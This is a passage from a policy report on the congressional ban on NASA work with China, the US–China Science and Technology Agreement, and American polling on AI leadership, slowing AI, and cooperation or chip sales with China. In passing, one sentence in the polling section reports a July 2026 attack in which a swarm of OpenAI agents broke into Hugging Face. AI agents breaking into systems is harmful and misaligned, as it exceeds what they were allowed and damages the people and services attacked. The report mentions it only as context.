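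The Justice Department answered first, in September. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to conduct diplomacy, including the choice of when to talk, about what, and through whom. Congress, it argued, can't use its control of money to take away a power it couldn't take away directly. Holdren could therefore meet Chinese officials as the president's agent. His staff could prepare papers, book travel, hire translators and buy small gifts, because the president's right to hold talks would mean little without such support.

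But the department concluded that the clause could still bar work that was not itself diplomatic, including much of the work needed to carry out an agreement. If Holdren negotiated energy-efficiency targets with China, for example, Congress could refuse to pay for a conference at which American companies worked out how to meet them, but it could not stop his office from preparing for the next round of talks by checking how well an agreement was working.

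GAO reached the opposite conclusion in October. Armstrong (2011) testified for the agency, in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, that the ban's wording was plain and that the science office did not deny its meetings fell under the ban. Since Congress had made no money available for the meetings, the office had also broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided. GAO declined to judge whether the ban was constitutional because it considers that a question for the courts.

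The two opinions conflict less than they appear to, because GAO decided what the law said, while the Justice Department decided whether it could bind the president's diplomats. Only a court could have settled the second question, and GAO knew of none that had considered it, so each side could maintain that it was right. At a House hearing on November 2, Wolf said that "following the law is not voluntary for administration officials," SpaceNews reported. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Holdren defended the talks by citing their value to the country and the Justice Department's advice.

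A president may be free to send his science adviser to Beijing, but Congress controls the funding for the adviser's office. In July the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would give the office $3 million, less than half of its $6.6 million budget, and Wolf's subcommittee cited the office's "disregard" for the ban, according to Physics Today.

### Fifteen years of the ban

Congress has kept the NASA ban in its yearly spending laws long after Wolf left office. The current version also applies to researchers with NASA grants. It allows exceptions, which according to IANS require a specific authorization and a certification to Congress and the FBI. This is easier than passing a new law for each project, as the 2011 text required, but an official still has to sign a statement that a hostile committee can read.

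Members continue to look for violations. In February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, wrote to NASA and the FBI about a 2024 paper by Stanford and Chinese scientists. In the paper, the scientists acknowledged support from NASA and thanked a Chinese university for time on its supercomputer. The two chairmen asked whether anyone had obtained a waiver for the grant and how many waivers applicants had sought since 2015. In June a Washington Examiner editorial, *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), called for strict enforcement.

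The chairmen pointed out that all the authors were from Stanford or China. This matters because the ban covers only "bilateral" work. The Justice Department read the clause as covering agreements that are both bilateral and cooperative, so adding other countries to a project with China may make it lawful. That is an odd result if the worry is that China will learn something, since Chinese scientists can learn as much from a project with ten countries as from one with two.

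The ban may soon get wider or more permanent. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a NASA bill that would bar the agency from any cooperation with China, according to Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years*. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban to every federal agency and every scientist with federal funding. By August the rule had drawn nearly half a million public comments, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state-run outlet summarized a Washington Post report. The Post analyzed 50,000 of the comments and found about 88 percent negative. The administration's rule was due to take effect in October, but Congress delayed it until December in a stopgap spending bill with support from both parties.

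### The Science and Technology Agreement

Jimmy Carter's administration signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, the same month the two countries established full diplomatic relations. It is an executive agreement, so the Senate never voted on it. It commits both governments to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" contacts between their agencies, universities and other institutions. It also set up a joint commission to coordinate the work. According to the Justice Department, by 2011 the commission was managing accords on subjects such as farming, health, the environment and nuclear safety.

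The agreement put the White House science office in charge on the American side. In January 2011 Holdren signed an extension to April 2016, but three months later Wolf's clause barred his office from spending money on work under the agreement. Other agencies could still run their own projects under it, because the clause named only NASA and the science office.

The original agreement was to last five years, and both governments have to agree to each extension. Each renewal therefore gives critics in Congress a chance to stop the agreement without passing a law, if they can persuade the administration that renewing it would be too politically damaging. The Biden administration renewed the agreement in December 2024, but in a narrower form after pressure from members. Some members also introduced bills that would require notice to Congress.

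### Why some cooperation lasted

In each case, what happened next depended largely on what someone would have to do to resume or continue the work.

| Case | How Congress acted | What it took to resume or continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | House investigation, 1998–99 | A US letter calling past work legal and beneficial | Never resumed with the weapons academy |
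| Commercial satellites | Defense bill, 1998 | A new act of Congress | Reform after nearly 15 years |
| NASA | Funding ban, renewed yearly since 2011 | Certification to Congress and the FBI | Ban still in force |
| Science and Technology Agreement | Pressure before renewal | Consent of both governments | Continues in narrower form |

The funding ban on NASA lapses unless Congress repeats it each year, yet it has already lasted about as long as the satellite rule, which was a permanent statute. Committees tend to start from last year's text, and a member who wants to remove a clause against China has to explain why.

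The kind of Chinese partner also mattered. American laboratories could work with the civilian nuclear institute again within about six years, but not with the weapons academy. Having a civilian partner did not protect NASA, though. In 2011 Congress barred it from even hosting Chinese officials, while the Energy Department agreed to build a nuclear security center with China. The sensitivity of the subject doesn't explain the difference, since nuclear security is at least as sensitive as astronomy. The likelier explanation is that Wolf used his subcommittee's control over the budgets of NASA and the science office. With so few cases this remains a guess, but it suggests that cooperation is safest when it doesn't depend on one chairman.

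Supporters of cooperation also had more success when they could name a benefit to Americans that didn't depend on trusting China. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, few people in Washington needed convincing that terrorists shouldn't get radioactive material from anywhere. The claim that joint science builds trust was much harder to defend after the Cox report, as Brooks found when he tried to get the word "beneficial" into a letter.

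### Where the comparison with AI fails

Congress could stop NASA from cooperating with China by cutting off money because NASA is publicly funded, but most of the leading American work on AI happens in private companies. If Congress applied a copy of Wolf's clause to NIST, whose staff test AI models for the government, NIST scientists could still, on the Justice Department's reasoning, join a US delegation and explain to Chinese officials what a joint test might involve, but they probably couldn't run the test. OpenAI or Anthropic could run it with their own money because the clause wouldn't apply to them. To restrict the companies, Congress would have to regulate what private citizens do, as Hawley's bill would, or tighten export rules.

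Bill Clinton's administration could tell its own weapons laboratories to work with China, and their scientists were eager to do so, but a president can't order an AI company to show its safety methods to a Chinese competitor. If a company wants to share them without a government program, no official decides in advance which secrets it must leave out, whereas the six agencies did this for the nuclear laboratories.

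A suitable Chinese partner would also be harder to find in AI than in nuclear science. American nuclear scientists could turn to an institute that said it had done no weapons research since 1970. Among AI companies, the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as supporting the Chinese military. Some civilian universities in China study AI safety, but companies own the systems that most need testing.

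The nuclear laboratories could also cooperate on security measures, such as cameras that watch vaults, without teaching anyone to build a warhead. Protecting a model's files from theft is a fairly close equivalent, and probably the easiest AI topic to defend in Congress on this precedent. Tests for dangerous abilities are more like work on warhead safety, because people who learn what makes a model dangerous may also learn how to make a more capable one. The State Department kept warhead safety out of the exchange even in the 1990s, when relations with China were better.

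Cooperation on AI would be easier to justify to Congress in one respect than the nuclear laboratory exchange was, because a president could say that the United States would learn something too. The founders of the exchange could say that mainly about intelligence on China's weapons program. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests to China's 45 or 46, so China had far more to learn from any exchange of nuclear know-how. Chinese AI developers are much closer to their American rivals, and they run models that Americans would like to examine.

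## What polls find on leading in AI and on slowing it down

A president who wants to make China an offer that Congress dislikes might look to the public for support. Most Americans think their country should lead in AI, and most also want companies to develop it more slowly. Measured support for each goal depends on whether pollsters ask about the two separately or make people choose between them.

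### How much people care about leading

In spring 2025 RAND, a policy research organization, asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent gave a 6 or higher, and 37 percent gave a 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72 percent again answered 6 or higher.

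The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question between June 22 and 28, 2026, but only about developing AI. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too or not at all important.

Support was 72 percent in RAND's poll and 43 percent in Pew's little more than a year later, but most of the gap comes from which answers each organization counted as support. RAND counted every answer above the middle of its scale. Pew's 43 percent leaves out people who answered "somewhat important," and adding them gives 77 percent, slightly more than RAND found. Similarly, about 44 percent of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or a 10, which is close to Pew's 43 percent.

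RAND's published table numbers the answers from 1 to 11, although people answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Row 6 therefore shows the 13 percent who chose 5, the midpoint. A reader who mistook the row numbers for the answers would include that 13 percent and wrongly conclude that 85 percent had answered 6 or higher.

Wording may explain some of the remaining difference. RAND described a 10 as "critical to U.S. national interest," which reminded people of national security before they answered and could have raised its figure. AI also became less popular between the two surveys, which could have lowered Pew's. Two polls are not enough to separate these effects, and nobody knows whether a person who says "very important" to Pew would have given RAND a 9. But both surveys suggest that roughly three-quarters of Americans attach some importance to leading in AI and a little over four in ten attach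 a lot.

Neither of the two questions on leadership in RAND's survey compared AI with other national goals, so the survey can't show that the public wants winning the AI race to be "a top national priority," as RAND concluded. The survey did find that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from how people see China in general. If so, news about AI would do little to change it.

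### Party, age and who seems to be ahead

Republicans care more about leading in AI than Democrats do. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The gap between age groups was wider, at 56 percent of people aged 65 and over and 26 percent of those under 30. Among those under 30, 36 percent said that leading mattered little or not at all.

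Many Americans think the United States is already behind in AI. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing it, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Abiri's figures from early 2025 still showed American systems slightly ahead, so the public's view was more pessimistic than the measurements suggested.

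Gallup got less pessimistic answers when it asked whether the United States was falling behind "other countries," without naming China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 22 percent said it was falling behind, 34 percent said keeping pace and 12 percent said moving ahead. About a third were again unsure. Naming China may have made Pew's respondents more pessimistic, but Pew also asked about being ahead today, while Gallup asked about moving ahead.

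Schumer and others in Congress have cited China's progress to argue that the US should race harder. Democratic voters don't seem to draw the same conclusion. They were more likely than Republicans to tell Pew that China was ahead (43 percent to 30 percent) and less likely to say that leading in AI was very important.

### Too fast, and how competing with China ranks

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

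AP-NORC also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

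Competing with China came last among those six goals, but people rated each goal separately and could have called all six extremely important. A person who rates competition "somewhat" important may still be unwilling to compete any less. But the result is evidence against the idea that voters put the race above everything else, and it agrees well with Pew's 43 percent. Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, while the two parties hardly differed on human control.

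Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults the same week, from September 24 to 27, and found even more support for slowing down. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. According to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, another 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace and 5 percent wanted to speed up. In total, 77 percent favored slowing or stopping, compared with the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. Quinnipiac mentioned safety in the answer options, which gave people a reason to choose them, while AP-NORC asked only about speed.

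Earlier polls gave similar results on the pace of AI. In a January 2026 Fox News survey of registered voters, six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and one in three thought the pace was about right (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

Quinnipiac's figures suggest that these worries had grown before the incidents of summer 2026, such as the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In April 2025, 44 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. An earlier release under the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the figure was 55 percent by March 2026. In September, after the attack, it was 53 percent.

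Neither party has clearly won voters' trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 42 percent of registered voters polled that month thought Democrats would do a better job on AI, and 29 percent thought Republicans would. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, while Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so many voters with no strong view probably named a party. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

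### When people have to choose

Pollsters have asked several forced-choice questions, which make people pick between two goals, such as safety and staying ahead of China. More people chose the cautious option each time.

| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for caution |
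| Gallup | Keeping rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks to the country | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Avoiding stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
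| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Safety first | Innovation first | 81% for safety |

These margins are wide, but few of the questions told people about the possible downsides of caution. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. As *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the question, the careful option offered safety and didn't mention falling behind. Someone who assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway could choose it without giving anything up. Majorities in every group Balara mentions chose caution, although Republicans, men and voters over 65 were more willing than others to go fast. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that when Fox asked about goals again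 in May 2026, most voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, a comparison that didn't include China.

Gallup's question did mention slower development as a downside of rules, but it didn't mention China. The cautious option was also to "maintain" rules, which sounds like keeping the status quo, something people often prefer. Gallup didn't ask respondents which rules they had in mind. The parties were fairly close, with 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in favor of maintaining the rules.

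Change Research's poll came closest to the question Congress argues about. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and told them that stricter rules might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules. Even then, more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats or independents. The text doesn't give the size of the majority, which matters because a senator could ignore 52 percent more easily than 75 percent.

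Change Research found much the same in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters. Majorities in both parties accepted stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. A majority of respondents also wanted to keep the American lead and slow down China's AI development.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US nonprofit, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its main questions compared mandatory standards with either no regulation or a ban on systems more powerful than today's, so they tested which kind of regulation people want more than whether they would risk a Chinese lead. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also shows that support for a policy depends on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57 percent preferred to ban data centers from their area, but only 38 percent did when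 the alternative was a data center with guardrails. A cooperation offer could likewise get more support when the alternative is an unregulated race than when it is strict American rules that require nothing of China.

Quinnipiac asked about safety and China in separate questions. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. It adds that these results don't show how people would rank safety against competing with China. A politician who quotes only one of the numbers can make the public appear to support or oppose a race.

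### Pollsters with a cause

Several of the organizations behind these polls have their own goals for AI policy. TIME noted when it published AIPI's 2024 poll that the institute campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development. The poll's wording favored caution. The cautious option was described as keeping weapons away from terrorists, so people who chose it may have been worried about terrorism rather than the speed of AI. A second question in the survey of 1,040 people was worded more fairly. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 percent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China.

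The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found in its own October 2025 survey that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Other groups that sponsor polls lean toward competition. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, reports that 69 percent of voters would be concerned if adversaries such as China were winning the AI race (TechNet, 2025). The same poll found that 75 percent favor a single national AI policy, which many of those companies are asking for. Gallup partnered with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology. By mid-2024 the conservative America's New Majority Project had asked whether a Chinese lead or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and more people chose the Chinese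 lead. The group told readers that the threat from China could "soften support" for restrictions, but acknowledged that only a minority wanted rapid development.

These groups' results are similar to those of independent pollsters. Quinnipiac's 77 percent for slowing or stopping is close to the Future of Life Institute's figure, and its 69 percent on China is the same as TechNet's. Interest groups seem to influence the debate mainly by choosing which question to ask.

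How a pollster finds its respondents also matters. AP-NORC and Pew use standing panels, Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and Fox News draws names at random from a national voter file. AIPI recruited people who had signed up for online surveys, then weighted the answers to match the population. This makes its 4.2-point margin of error less meaningful, because such margins strictly apply only to random samples.

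AIPI's totals are safer to use than its subgroup results, because its findings by age differ from those of other polls. AIPI found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. But AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than older people about the speed of AI, and Quinnipiac's March poll found that concern hardly varied between Generation Z and the baby boomers. The polls asked different questions, so AIPI may still have measured a real difference between age groups.

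### Wanting to lead and to slow down

The two majorities overlap. In Gallup's survey, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 59 percent held both views, because 20 percent did not choose the first and 21 percent did not choose the second. The same calculation for Quinnipiac's 81 percent and 69 percent gives at least half.

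In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents reportedly also wanted the US to develop AI faster than China.

The wish to lead in AI and the wish to slow it down conflict less than they seem to. A country can slow down and stay ahead if its rivals are far behind or slow down too. But only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead, so many of those who want both must expect something else, perhaps that safety rules will cause little delay or that companies will catch up once their systems are safe.

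Others may want the United States to lead but care more about not losing control of the technology, and reveal that ranking only when a pollster makes them choose. Swartz reads Change Research's surveys this way. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, went further, saying she didn't see why the United States should do something merely because China was doing it.

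Respondents could also call safety important without having to accept a slower economy or a weaker army in return. A third of Pew's respondents didn't know which country was ahead. Some people probably formed both opinions during the interview and would change either one if a politician they trusted explained what they would have to give up for it.

### Slowing down alone, or by agreement

These questions are about American companies and American rules, and none measures whether Americans would make a deal with China. The closest ones are about working with friendly countries. Gallup found that 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and only 14 percent wanted the United States to work alone, but the options didn't include China as a partner.

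A person who chooses caution in these polls may still reject a deal with China. She might want strict rules for OpenAI because she distrusts its managers, but she might distrust the Chinese government even more. AIPI's respondents favored mandatory standards at home, and majorities in both parties also favored controls on exporting AI to adversaries.

The opposite case is just as possible. A voter who told Fox News that the country should go fast to stay ahead of China might accept limits on both countries, since the United States wouldn't necessarily lose its lead. The question offered only a unilateral slowdown, so that is all he would be rejecting. The shares who put safety first (81 percent) and who want speed (two in ten) therefore can't be used to estimate support for and opposition to an agreement with Beijing.

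To measure that support, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should slow its own AI development if China did the same and inspectors could check. Leaving the inspectors out of the question for half the sample would show how much of the support depends on verification.

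## What polls find on cooperating with China and sharing technology with it

Americans have become much more willing to work with China since 2024, but most still don't want it to have American AI technology. Pollsters have often asked about relations with China and exports but hardly ever about an agreement on AI, so any estimate of support for one has to rely on related questions.

### How views of China have changed since 2024

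Since 2006, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy think tank, has asked Americans in its Chicago Council Survey whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of China's power. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent chose cooperation in July 2025, up from 40 percent in 2024. By July 2026, 57 percent chose cooperation and 40 percent chose limiting China's power, as Kafura reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026).

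The first jump came from Democrats, whose support for cooperation rose from 47 to 66 percent, and independents, whose support rose from 44 to 56 percent. Only 33 percent of Republicans agreed, leaving the widest gap between the parties since the question was first asked. In 2026 Republican support rose to 43 percent, according to the South Korean journalist 최 (2026) in *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요*. Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, about six in ten of the party, still prefer to limit China's power, by 63 to 36 percent, while 57 percent of other Republicans want cooperation.

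The timing suggests that Americans were partly reacting to their own president. Democrats changed their minds in the year Trump returned to office and raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and Republicans in the year he went to Beijing and sought better relations. 최 reports that the Council could not tell whether people thought better of China or worse of Trump's policies. If the tariffs were the reason, some Democratic support for cooperation may not last beyond his presidency. The current level is not a record, since 68 percent favored cooperation in 2019.

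Other pollsters found the same shift. The share of Americans who told Pew that China was an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in spring 2026, according to an opinion article in The Business Times, *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026). The article attributes the change more to fatigue with confrontation than to affection for Beijing. In May 2026, YouGov found that 35 percent of Americans wanted a closer relationship with China and 15 percent wanted a more distant one, down from 33 percent three years earlier.

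Fewer Americans fear China, but few regard it as a partner. In March 2026 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, NPR and Ipsos asked 1,025 adults to choose a description of the country. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 37 percent called China a rival, 21 percent an adversary, 18 percent a necessary partner and 2 percent an ally. In 2021, 31 percent called it a rival and 29 percent an adversary. The combined share for those two answers therefore fell only from 60 to 58 percent, and most of the change was from "adversary" to "rival."

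Support for cooperation with China varies by age as well as party. Between 2024 and 2025, it rose from 38 to 59 percent among Generation Z and from 42 to 58 percent among millennials, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*.

### What people mean by cooperation

The highest figure for cooperation comes from a May 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a center-left think tank. Sagatelova and Guha (2026), in *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, report that 69 percent wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align. The alternative was "trying to stop China at every turn," which would put off many fairly hawkish voters. Sagatelova and Guha add that the figure is more than double the share who said "something similar" in 2023. That phrase suggests the earlier question was worded differently,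 so the comparison is rough.

When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs offered Americans a middle option, cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary, 60 percent chose it, according to *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. Many of those who choose "friendly cooperation" in the two-way question probably hold this mixed view. A president who wants talks on AI and a senator who wants chip controls could both cite them for support.

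A June 2025 survey by NORC and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, asked about something closer to official talks. The question was about more cooperation on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries," according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts support at 59 percent. This is almost the same as the Council's result, although the Committee favors better relations and the Council's question named an alternative.

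In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs also asked Americans how important several goals were for relations with China. Sixty-two percent called avoiding a military conflict very important, 58 percent said the same of keeping America's technological edge, and 43 percent said so of working with China on issues of common concern. Among Democrats, 66 percent rated work on common concerns very important and 57 percent rated the technological edge that way, compared with 23 and 68 percent of Republicans. An offer to cooperate on AI involves both common concerns and the technological edge, so the two parties' voters may judge it by different standards.

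For *What Americans Think About American Power Today*, Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) asked 1,500 American adults in late 2025 how their own lives would change if China became more powerful than the United States. Sixty-two percent expected their lives to stay the same or improve, and 14 percent expected them to become much worse. Chivvis and colleagues doubt that the public would make large sacrifices to keep the United States ahead. That inference is reasonable for power in general, but the question didn't mention AI, and someone who isn't worried about China's overall influence might still worry about a Chinese lead in AI.

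### Questions about an AI agreement

Very few polls have asked directly about an AI agreement with China, and one of those covered only Republicans. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 percent supported a negotiated agreement, 9 percent opposed it and 14 percent weren't sure.

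The wording made it very easy to say yes. Respondents were told that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence." The rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. The question named a president whom most Republicans like and mentioned nothing the United States would have to do in return. If Morning Consult asked the questions in their published order, respondents had also just answered eight others on the dangers and oversight of AI.

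A Republican could support this agreement and reject every deal that Beijing would actually sign. Still, fewer than one in ten Republicans objected to the idea of negotiating, although most Republican voters wanted to limit China's power when the Council asked two months later. Many Republicans apparently find a deal with China acceptable if it looks like a victory.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, *AI Toplines* (2026), included a more balanced question, but it was about working with "other countries" rather than China. Fifty-five percent supported and 26 percent opposed working with them on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation. Republicans were in favor by 49 to 33 percent and independents by 60 to 16 percent. Among the 15 measures that the institute compared by party, this one had the least support from both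 Democrats and Republicans.

The question described supporters as wanting to coordinate with allies and opponents as fearing that American progress would slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." An agreement that included China would remove that objection and might poll above 55 percent, but it might also poll lower because respondents would have to trust China to keep its word.

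It is even harder to find polls on a mutual slowdown with China, a treaty limiting advanced AI, or an international agency to inspect AI developers. Most of the polls on relations with China predate the September 2026 summit, so they cannot measure reactions to the incident channel or the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a proper test is a survey about lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. It gave them a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a ban before asking for their decision. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material.

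Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing. One was that a treaty would constrain the United States and its allies, and enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage. Another was that these weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, which included the risk that the weapons would get out of control.

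In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports support of 75 percent among Republicans and 77 percent among Democrats. Overall support was 81 percent in March 2024.

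This is much better evidence than a bare yes-or-no question, because many people backed the treaty after hearing the best case against it and agreeing with part of that case. The warning that enemies would gain the upper hand is also close to what members of Congress say about slowing AI development. Most respondents found that warning persuasive, but it did not decide the matter for most of them.

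An AI agreement with China would differ from this treaty in several ways that could reduce support for it. The treaty would be open to many countries, including American allies, while a bilateral deal would depend on China alone. Few people would miss autonomous weapons, but limits on training AI models could delay products they use and reduce the value of companies in their pension funds. An agency checking compliance would also have to inspect American companies' data centers as well as military sites.

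The survey question was also about working to create a treaty, an early step that requires little commitment. Someone who favors that effort may dislike the resulting text, which is what the Senate would vote on.

### Sharing research and models

Support drops sharply when pollsters ask about giving China something. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,068 adult citizens whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. Ten percent said yes and 53 percent said no. The same people favored sharing medical research by 39 to 31 percent.

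The contrast suggests that many Americans object more to cooperating on AI than to cooperating with China. Voters might see a joint test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon as either public health or AI research, depending on who described it to them first. Sharing research "with Chinese companies" also sounds like helping a competitor, so the result may not reflect how people would view an exchange between government laboratories.

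The public is more relaxed about Chinese students, who also carry know-how between the countries. In the March 2026 poll by the Council, NPR and Ipsos, 53 percent opposed limiting their number in the United States. But 69 percent of Republicans wanted limits, up 12 points since 2019.

Majorities also oppose sharing AI software and hardware. The AI Policy Institute found 64 percent in favor of export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent against. The question included the objection that such controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. Republicans supported the controls by 72 to 13 percent and Democrats by 61 to 19 percent. In an earlier poll by the institute, in 2024, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, according to TIME's *Voters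 Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked a broader question, covering all "sensitive high-tech products." In March 2026, 69 percent of respondents wanted to prohibit American companies from selling them to China, including 87 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. Calling the products "sensitive" probably raised these figures a little.

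Democratic support for the ban fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025, the same year that many Democrats turned toward cooperation. Attitudes to China therefore affect views on technology. But most Democrats still opposed the sales in 2025, and their support for the ban has since recovered slightly.

### Selling AI chips

The most detailed question on chips comes from a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, conducted for the conservative think tank American Compass from May 1 to 5, 2026. Respondents first read a short argument for selling AI chips to China and one for prohibiting the sales, then chose between them. They were then told about a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it whichever option they had chosen.

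According to American Compass (2026), 58 percent of respondents ended up wanting to ban all chip sales to China, 33 percent would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats supported a total ban. Members of Generation Z were the least strict, with 39 percent supporting a total ban, but only 12 percent of them would sell China the most advanced chips. Selling only the less advanced chips resembles Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, so a majority seems to oppose that decision.

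American Compass itself calls for a complete ban. Its question was reasonably fair to both sides, but it opened with the statement that the United States was "far ahead of China" in advanced chips. Few of Pew's respondents thought their country was ahead in AI, so this was probably news to many people, and it gave them a reason to want to protect that lead.

American Compass also asked opponents of chip sales which argument they found most compelling. The most popular was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Fewer than one in five chose the argument that the US is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Some supporters of a chip ban may therefore be worried about AI itself, and a safety agreement that excluded chip sales wouldn't conflict with that worry.

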